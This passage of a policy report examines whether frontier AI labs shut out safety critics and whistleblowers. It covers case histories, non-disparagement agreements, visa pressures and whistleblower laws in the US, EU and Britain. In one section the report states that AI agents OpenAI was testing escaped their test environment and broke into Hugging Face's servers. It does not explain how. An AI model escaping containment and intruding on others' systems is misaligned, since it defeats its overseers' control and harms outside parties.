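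| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | OpenAI was racing recklessly to build more capable AI | Resigned in April 2024 | It is proud of its safety record and welcomes debate | Founded a forecasting nonprofit |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had come second to products | Resigned in May 2024 | Its chief executive agreed that it had more to do | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | OpenAI restricted what he could publish | Resigned in October 2024 | – | Nonprofit policy work |
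| Devin Kim, xAI | xAI neglected safety | Says xAI fired him in September 2025 | No immediate comment on his lawsuit | President of the Center for AI Safety |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Advanced AI could be extremely dangerous | OpenAI fired them around 1 October 2026 | They mishandled sensitive information | None reported by the end of October 2026 |

### Critics who left Google and OpenAI

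Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent nonprofit.

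Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him, officially for a leak, according to *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 blog post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Six months earlier, Aschenbrenner had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. But he says OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than just warning him because of a memo he had written about its security. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

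In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence, and he later founded an investment fund. The leak allegation evidently did not deter his investors. A lab might be more cautious about hiring him, because it would have to trust him with unreleased models.

Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote in May 2024 that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had more to do. Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

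Daniel Kokotajlo worked in OpenAI's governance division. He accused the company of "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do anything a human can. Fortune (2024) reported in August that he also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI.

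A critic may struggle to prove they are reliable, as one of Kokotajlo's claims shows. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported in June 2024. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later wrote to Altman that Microsoft had reversed its denial and that it had tested the model in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. A hiring manager who had read only the denial might have wrongly concluded that Kokotajlo spread rumours.

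Before he left OpenAI, Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, explained why he preferred a nonprofit. Fortune (2024) reported in October that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish. He also thought people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from someone in the industry. A job at another lab would not have solved that problem, so his move is poor evidence that labs were shutting him out.

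### Equity in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The news site Vox revealed that the agreement had no end date and barred people from saying they had signed it. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Suppose Joan Pike has earned $1 million in equity at Lab A by the time she resigns. If Lab A offered her an extra $1 million for her silence, she could refuse and be no worse off than before. Under terms like OpenAI's, refusing could cost her the $1 million she thought she already owned. She might also learn about the condition only when she left, after losing most of her power to negotiate.

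Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the Vox story, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. The company then released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where it had also promised not to criticise them.

Even if Altman's statement is accurate, the terms could have discouraged employees from speaking out. If everyone who fears losing their equity signs and keeps quiet, the company never needs to take any back.

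In July 2024 whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that they had filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald (2024). OpenAI said its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and asked whether OpenAI followed such rules itself.

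Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained milder non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged the clauses in July 2024 and said that some agreements had not made clear whether people could disclose them. He said that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to equity and that people who had signed could disclose them and raise safety concerns.

A non-disparagement agreement can make Joan's job search harder, even though it doesn't stop anyone from hiring her. If Lab B asks why she left Lab A, an honest answer could break her promise. Lab A can still give Lab B its own account unless it has made her the same promise.

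### The "right to warn"

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind, one of them a former employee, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to adopt four principles, which VentureBeat described as protections for whistleblowers and critics.

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people had already earned.
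2. They would let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let staff raise concerns openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting them had failed.

The signers said that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Some also feared "various forms of retaliation", given what had happened to others in the industry.

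About half of the signers withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). All four who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, whereas Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, signed openly. One signer from DeepMind is too few to show whether OpenAI staff were more afraid. Nanda was also criticising an industry in which OpenAI, rather than his employer, was the main target that summer.

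OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, sympathised with the signers but thought their letter included little about what safe development would involve. He noted that their agreements with the company may have prevented them from saying more.

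The four principles concern how a company treats its own current and former staff. If Lab A adopted them, it could not punish Joan by giving her a misleading reference. But Joan has never worked for Lab B, so Lab B could adopt all four and still refuse to hire her for criticising Lab A.

### An engineer's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024 and rose to a leading position within months. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) summarised his allegations.

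Kim says he tried to put safeguards on xAI's chatbot, Grok, and repeatedly warned that neglecting safety would lead the company to break the law. According to the lawsuit, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions. Kim alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief company leaders on AI safety. No court has tested these claims, and neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately commented.

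About nine months after Kim's dismissal, and a week before the lawsuit, the Center for AI Safety announced that he would be its president. He might have wanted to run a nonprofit, or he might have applied to other labs first without success. According to reports, the lawsuit concerns only how xAI treated him while he worked there.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The clearest recent dispute began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

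All three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before OpenAI fired them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). On 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later called this a "breach of trust" and said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

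*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three gave different accounts of the firings. Korbak said the company told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

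OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but did not disclose details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

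Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy. But it makes it hard for the three to prove their innocence, because the messages that could show whether they leaked anything may be gone. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about security. The police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

The timing of the posts does not settle the dispute either. OpenAI had tolerated public criticism from the three for weeks, which fits its claim that it did not fire them for speaking out. But it could also have been looking for another reason to fire them. A detailed, dated account of the violations would help distinguish the two explanations, although publishing one might reveal the information OpenAI wanted to protect.

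On 8 October the three published a letter saying their abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. They also feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outside auditors' access. OpenAI continued its work with METR, and in November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other outside groups to assess OpenAI's work from inside the company.

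Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who shared safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

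According to the lawmakers, two employees told OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives defended the quick pace of testing by pointing to the release schedule. The lawmakers did not say that OpenAI had punished either employee.

OpenAI's public explanation could hurt the three researchers' careers even if OpenAI never privately contacts another lab. Safety researchers often need access to unreleased models, and every hiring manager at a rival can read OpenAI's claim that it fired these three for mishandling sensitive information. Managers who doubt the claim can't easily check it. In the earlier model, the accusation is a shared cause that could make every lab reject the same person.

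A dismissal for misconduct could also put someone on a former employer's do-not-rehire list. The reports about Meta's list do not connect it to safety objections. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has put the three on such a list, or that any frontier lab shares one with its rivals.

### Employees who objected and kept their jobs

Not everyone who objects in public loses their job. In March 2026 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, a statement of views from people outside a lawsuit, in support of Anthropic after the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, among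 the employees who filed the brief.

There are no known reports that Google or OpenAI punished anyone for signing. However, the employees mostly criticised the government, arguing that punishing Anthropic would damage the American AI industry, which includes their own employers. Dean was also too senior for his experience to show what would happen to a junior engineer.

A related open letter was a better test because nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI were asking their own leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. OpenAI had just signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over that deal, saying such questions "deserved more deliberation than they got".

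Large groups have some protection, and they can also influence a company's decisions. In 2018 Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, in which the military used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images, and their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the contract. Joan has no such protection if she is the only person on her team who knows that Lab A skipped its tests.

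### Sixty days to find a sponsor

A lab can seriously harm a foreign worker by keeping them out of the industry for even a short time. Many researchers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship. If the job ends, the worker normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave the country. Britain usually gives sponsored workers a similar period.

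Suppose Joan has an H-1B visa and Lab A fires her after she complains. Lab B is interested in hiring her but spends ten weeks checking whether the news stories about her are true. An American with savings could wait that long, but Joan may have to leave the United States after about eight and a half weeks, so a delay can have the same effect as a rejection.

The deadline also limits how many labs she can try. In the earlier example of four labs that each independently reject her half the time, applying to only two would raise her chance of getting no offer from 6% to 25%. She could avoid much of this risk by getting another offer before she speaks out, but someone who has just discovered a danger may not want to wait.

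The risk is greatest for visa holders whose families also depend on the visa. They have more reason than citizens to keep quiet, even if no lab has ever blacklisted anyone.

### Why the known careers are a poor guide

Anthropic hired Leike quickly, which is strong evidence that the frontier labs had not all agreed in 2024 to blacklist one another's prominent critics.

His experience may not apply to less famous people, because a lab loses less by rejecting them. Anthropic also presents itself as especially careful about safety, so his criticism of OpenAI probably made him more attractive to Anthropic. A researcher who said that every lab was moving too fast would be criticising Anthropic too.

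Jacob Coxon is closer to that position. He worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives. Because he moved between the labs before he issued that warning, the move doesn't show whether they would hire him now.

The moves to nonprofits are even harder to interpret. Brundage explained why he wanted to leave the industry, and Kokotajlo objected to the race to build AGI, which he would have encountered at any frontier lab. There is less public information about what Gebru or Kim would have preferred. To tell whether they chose nonprofits or were shut out of other labs, we would need to know whether they applied to those labs, what the labs decided and why.

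None of the six people in the table who were fired, or say they were, has publicly moved to another frontier lab. One of the three who resigned has. This could mean that labs are reluctant to hire someone another lab has fired, but the groups are far too small to establish a pattern. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had also been out of work for only a few weeks when the reports covered here appeared, and hiring at that level can take longer.

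The table also leaves out people who never spoke publicly. Suppose 100 researchers share the same serious concern. Ten have savings, a strong reputation and no visa to worry about, so they speak out, and nine of them find good jobs. The other 90 keep quiet because they expect every lab to reject them. A table of the public cases would show 90% of critics doing well, but it would not show whether the silent researchers were right to be afraid.

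Quiet rejections are missing too. If Lab B turns down a junior engineer because a former colleague described her as a troublemaker, she has nothing to show a reporter and may not suspect that her objections at Lab A were the reason.

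## Which laws protect a worker who is refused jobs for speaking out?

A law helps someone like Joan Pike only if it covers what she reported and applies to companies that have never employed her. Many whistleblower laws meet only the first condition, because legislators wrote them to stop retaliation by current employers. California law meets both for people who report lawbreaking, but many of the practices that worry AI researchers are legal.

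### Reporting lawbreaking in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important existing protection for frontier lab staff, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI. The section forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The report can be mistaken, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken the law.

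The section also protects employees who made such a report "in any former employment", according to the text published by FindLaw. If Lab B hired Joan and then fired her because she had reported Lab A, she could sue Lab B.

Another section, 98.6, covers a company that refuses to hire her. If it rejects an applicant because of a report that section 1102.5 protects, the applicant "shall be entitled to employment" and to lost wages, according to the text on FindLaw. Applicants can also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, as the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Filing a Retaliation Complaint* explains. They normally have one year from the retaliation, according to the department's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. Joan could easily spend that year not knowing why Lab B rejected her.

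Section 98.6 creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This helps someone fired a week after complaining more than it helps an applicant, because the 90 days start with the report, and Joan may still be working at Lab A when they end. The presumption also favours "the employee's claim", so a court might not extend it to applicants at all.

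### Reporting danger under SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

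This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Joan would probably qualify because she tests models for dangerous abilities, but an engineer who came across the same danger while making a chatbot faster probably would not. A critic quoted by OnLabor pointed out that contractors and external auditors are also excluded. An earlier draft covered contractors and all employees of frontier developers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that a late amendment narrowed the coverage.

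SB 53 may protect more people indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a lab that violates its framework also breaks state law. Any employee, including the chatbot engineer, can report that violation under section 1102.5. However, these protections apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

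It is unclear whether SB 53 would help Joan against a lab that refused to hire her for reporting a catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't mention applicants. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code protects applicants for conduct covered by Chapter 5, but the legislature put SB 53's protections in a new Chapter 5.1. Joan could point to a general phrase in section 98.6 about applicants who exercise "any rights afforded them", but the paragraph that entitles applicants to a job does not repeat it. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding a reference to Chapter 5.1 in section 98.6.

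### California's old blacklisting law

Under sections 1050 to 1054 of the Labor Code, a company commits a crime if it uses "any misrepresentation" to prevent a former employee from getting work, or tries to. The worker can also sue for three times their losses. Justia's *Chapter 4. Reemployment Privileges* (2010) has the full text, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1050* shows that the main section had the same wording in July 2025.

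Unlike the whistleblower laws, these sections apply regardless of what the worker reported or to whom. They would protect Joan even if she had only complained at a staff meeting, or had never complained at all.

A company may truthfully explain why someone left if another employer asks. If it volunteers the information, or uses a secret sign to convey something different from its words, a court can treat that as initial evidence of a violation. For example, if an executive at Lab A phoned Lab B unprompted and called Joan a thief, the lack of a request would count against Lab A, but Lab A could defend itself by showing that she had stolen something.

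Labor Code section 1050 punishes a company that lies to keep a former employee from getting a job, but not a company that believes the lie and refuses to hire the worker. It also does not cover a company's own do-not-rehire list, because a federal court held in 2009 that the section applies only to misrepresentations made to other prospective employers, according to a law firm's summary, *Labor Code § 1050. Misrepresentation preventing former employee from obtaining employment; Misdemeanor*.

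A truthful reference can be as damaging as a false one. If Lab B asks why Joan left and Lab A replies that she reported Lab A to the authorities, Lab A has not violated section 1050. Lab B would violate section 98.6 by rejecting her for that report, but only if section 1102.5 protected it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which regulate frontier developers, take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. But both acts create new legal duties for developers, so an employee who reports a breach of them will be reporting a violation of law.

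The general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois matter more here because they also cover dangerous activity that is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois should count as an exception too. According to LawAI, its law protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. Neither state requires a danger on the scale of the 50 casualties in SB 53.

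Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also forbids employers from harming a former employee's job prospects in retaliation, and Illinois has a similar ban. Joan could use these laws against Lab A if it warned other labs about her. They are much less useful against Lab B, because they mainly regulate how employers treat their own current and former staff.

### Fraud and federal law

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers, but two laws cover financial wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies and their contractors who report securities violations or certain kinds of fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report to financial regulators, who may also receive a reward for reporting.

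Sarbanes-Oxley also applies to prospective employers, because the Labor Department's rules under it define "employee" to include someone applying for a job. If Joan had reported fraud at Lab A and a publicly traded company then refused to hire her because of her report, she could file a complaint against that company.

A safety problem can become a fraud if a company misleads investors about it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI employees made this argument in their 2024 complaint, alleging that the company had misrepresented itself to investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by that logic, if a company made no safety promises and developed a dangerous model, its employees would have no protection for saying so.

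Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against anyone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The ban covers people other than the worker's employer, so it could apply to an executive at either lab. But prosecutors would have to bring the case, and the ban would not cover a report about something legal.

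### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

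The bill would protect workers who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Workers could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect only reports of federal violations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

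Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the Act's wording about an appropriate response would require a worker to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. A lab could add a weak safeguard and then claim that it had responded. They suggest deleting the phrase, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains.

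The bill would forbid an employer to "blacklist" a worker, "directly or indirectly", and covers discrimination after a job ends. That would clearly stop Lab A from asking other labs to reject Joan because of a protected report. It is less clear whether the bill would stop another lab, such as Lab B, from rejecting her. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays "a covered individual" for work. Lab B has never paid Joan, but it pays its own staff, who are covered individuals. Joan is also a covered individual because she used to work for Lab A, so her lawyer could argue that the ban protects her from both labs. A court might disagree, because the bill never mentions applicants.

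The time limits could also be a problem. In some cases a worker could go to court up to ten years after the violation, but she would first have to complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days for a decision. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from aviation law, which gives workers only 90 days to file, as Wilson and colleagues note. If that limit applied here, Joan could lose her claim over a phone call before she learned about the call.

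The bill would give a worker twice the back pay she is owed, but this may be less generous than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash half, doubling it would give an engineer about $557,000 for each lost year, the same as her full pay. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, and to protect foreign workers whose visas depend on their employer and researchers at outside evaluators, whom the labs don't employ.

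### The European Union and Britain

Article 19 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation in any form and, unusually, lists blacklisting across a sector or industry as an example, whether the agreement behind it is formal or informal. Its other examples include bad references and damage to a person's reputation. The directive protects former workers, contractors and trainees as well as current employees.

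The directive covers breaches of EU law in certain areas, which since 2 August 2026 have included the EU's AI Act. An act can count as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating it, which may help people who report loopholes. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a model before finishing its safety tests might be a breach.

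Each EU country has its own law to carry out the directive, and Joan's rights against a new employer would depend on that law. The directive's blacklisting example requires an agreement, so it would not cover labs that each refused to hire her without agreeing to do so. An arrangement between only two labs might not count as industry-wide. But the directive's list of examples of retaliation is not exhaustive, so she could still argue that a lab's refusal was retaliation in another form.

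Britain introduced a law specifically against blacklists in 2010, after the raid on the construction industry's card index. The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010 ban lists of trade union members or activists that are compiled to help employers discriminate against them. An applicant can bring a claim against a company that rejects them because of such a list. The regulations would help an electrician who was active in a union, but not a worker whose card recorded only that he had complained about safety. They would not cover a list of AI dissenters unless it concerned union activity.

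Britain's general whistleblower law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, covers dangers to health and safety even if nobody has broken the law, so it would protect Joan's report if she worked in London. But the Court of Appeal held in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) that it does not protect external job applicants, although there is an exception for the National Health Service (NHS).

### The laws compared

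In the table, a "contributing factor" means that the worker's report played some part in the employer's decision, even if the employer had other reasons. "Clear and convincing" evidence is stronger than civil cases usually require. California's general law uses both tests for employees, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains.

| Law | Who is covered | Protected reports | Can a rejected applicant sue the new employer? | Who must prove what | Main remedies |
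|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, sections 1102.5 and 98.6 | Employees and applicants | Violations of law | Yes | Employee: report was a contributing factor. Employer: clear and convincing evidence of another reason. Applicant: refusal was because of the report | The job, lost wages |
| California, SB 53 | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, violations of SB 53 | Unclear | Same as for employees above | Court order to stop the retaliation, legal fees |
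| California, sections 1050–1054 | Former employees | No report needed | No, only the former employer | Worker: a misrepresentation to another employer | Triple damages |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Probably not | Worker: retaliation for the report | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies and their contractors, applicants | Securities violations and fraud | Yes, if the company is covered | Worker: contributing factor. Employer: clear and convincing evidence | Reinstatement, back pay |
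| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, security lapses, poorly handled dangers | Unclear | Same as Sarbanes-Oxley | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Depends on national law | Worker: a report and later harm. Other side: a justified reason | Compensation under national law |
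| Britain, 2010 regulations | Union members and activists | No report needed | Yes | Worker: facts that suggest use of a blacklist. Employer: another explanation | £5,000 to £65,300 |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Current and former workers | Lawbreaking, dangers to health and safety | No, except in the NHS | Employer usually has to show its reason | Compensation without a fixed limit |

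The remedies under SB 53 are uncertain. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticised the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages. SB 53 does let a court stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it requires the court to consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak up.

### Joan's case

Suppose Joan works for Lab A in San Francisco. Her unfinished tests suggest that a new model could help hackers cause $50 million in damage, but no deaths or injuries. Lab A releases the model anyway, as its published safety framework allows. Joan has no reason to think the release is illegal. She reports the danger to her manager and to the Justice Department, and later criticises the release in public. Lab A fires her, and Labs B, C and D all turn her down.

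Joan probably has no whistleblower claim against Lab A in California. Section 1102.5 does not protect her because she did not report a violation of law. SB 53 covers people with her job, but $50 million is far below its $1 billion threshold. She could try to argue that Lab A fired her in violation of public policy, a separate claim that many states recognise. But Wilson and colleagues report that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific law that the employer broke.

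Joan's claims against the other three labs fail for the same reason. Section 98.6 protects applicants only for certain conduct, which does not include reporting a danger of this size that breaks no law. She would probably lose even if Lab B told her in writing that it was rejecting her because she had reported Lab A.

But suppose an executive at Lab A phoned Lab B and falsely said that Joan had stolen files. She could sue Lab A under section 1050, since that claim does not depend on what she reported. If the lie kept her from a job paying $1 million a year and she took one at a startup for $600,000, she would lose $400,000 in a year and could claim three times that, or $1.2 million. She would have to find out about the call first, and neither lab has much reason to tell her. If she had evidence of the call and of a promise by Lab B not to hire her, she might also have an antitrust claim.

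Now change one fact. Lab A's framework promised that it would finish the tests before release, so Lab A broke the law when it broke that promise. Section 1102.5 now protects Joan's reports, and section 98.6 applies to the labs that rejected her. Her case against Lab A is fairly strong if it fired her soon afterwards and had always given her good reviews. Her cases against the other three labs could each fail for a different reason:

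- Lab B believed the lie about the files. It rejected her as a suspected thief, not as a whistleblower, so Lab A is the one she should sue.
- Lab C read a news article about the dispute. It says that it objected to her public criticism, which section 1102.5 does not protect, and not to her report to the Justice Department. The article mentioned both.
- Lab D read the same article but hired someone with more experience. It would probably have rejected her anyway.

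Joan would need emails or a witness to show why each lab turned her down. Former employees often have reviews, messages and colleagues to support their claims, whereas an applicant may have only a rejection email.

Even a former employee can struggle to prove retaliation when the company gives another reason for firing them. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. They argue that it is almost impossible for anyone to prove that such a dismissal is retaliation.

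The federal bill would strengthen Joan's position in the original case, in which the release was legal. It has no $1 billion threshold, so she could argue that $50 million in likely damage was a substantial and specific danger. Lab A would reply that it had responded appropriately, and Labs B, C and D that the bill does not apply to them. A win could also take years. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett under the aviation law whose procedures the bill borrows.

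### Would broader protection go too far?

Companies worry that employees could use whistleblower laws to give away trade secrets, a concern LawAI takes seriously. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a lab could hire a rival's engineer and learn how the rival trained its best model. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals reproduce it.

Bills can avoid most of this by protecting only confidential reports to the government or within the company, as the federal bill does. Workers can also often describe a danger without revealing how the model works. Joan could report that a model broke into eight of ten test networks without explaining how Lab A trained it. Wilson and colleagues add that there are few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets.

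Workers have weaker protection when the danger they report breaks no law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The federal AI bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. If Joan had to reveal a trade secret to explain a danger that broke no law, Lab A could argue that her report was unlawful, so the bill did not protect her. Congress could close this gap by extending the trade secret immunity to every report the bill covers.

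Another worry is that employees will make weak complaints, perhaps because they sincerely fear something far-fetched or because they expect to be fired and want protection. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says the federal bill would probably not cover highly speculative fears, because the danger must be substantial and specific. An employer could also defeat an opportunistic complaint with records showing that it had already decided to fire the person. That defense would be harder if Congress adopted a proposal by Gitau and colleagues to presume retaliation whenever an employer acts within 90 days of a report.

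Claims by applicants are harder to handle, because labs reject many good people. If a lab interviews five former whistleblowers for one job, it must reject at least four, and each might suspect retaliation. The lab might respond by quietly screening out whistleblowers before the interview stage, where its reasons are harder to prove. Legislators could reduce weak claims by requiring applicants to show that the lab knew about their report. That would be fair to employers, but it would not stop labs from screening people out early.

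The most controversial extension would protect people who go to the press. SB 53 does not protect them, and the federal bill would not either. The EU directive does in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the United States and would exclude classified information. Companies could reasonably object that a disclosed secret stays public even if the employee turns out to be wrong. But without such a rule, Joan could report a danger through every official channel, get no response, and lose her protection by telling anyone else.

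## What else could prevent or expose blacklisting?

Two cases are hardest for the law: two chief executives agreeing by phone not to hire someone, and employers each refusing to hire someone without any agreement. Most voluntary measures would do little about either. The more useful ones would help someone report the phone call or make a rejection less damaging.

### Whistleblowing policies

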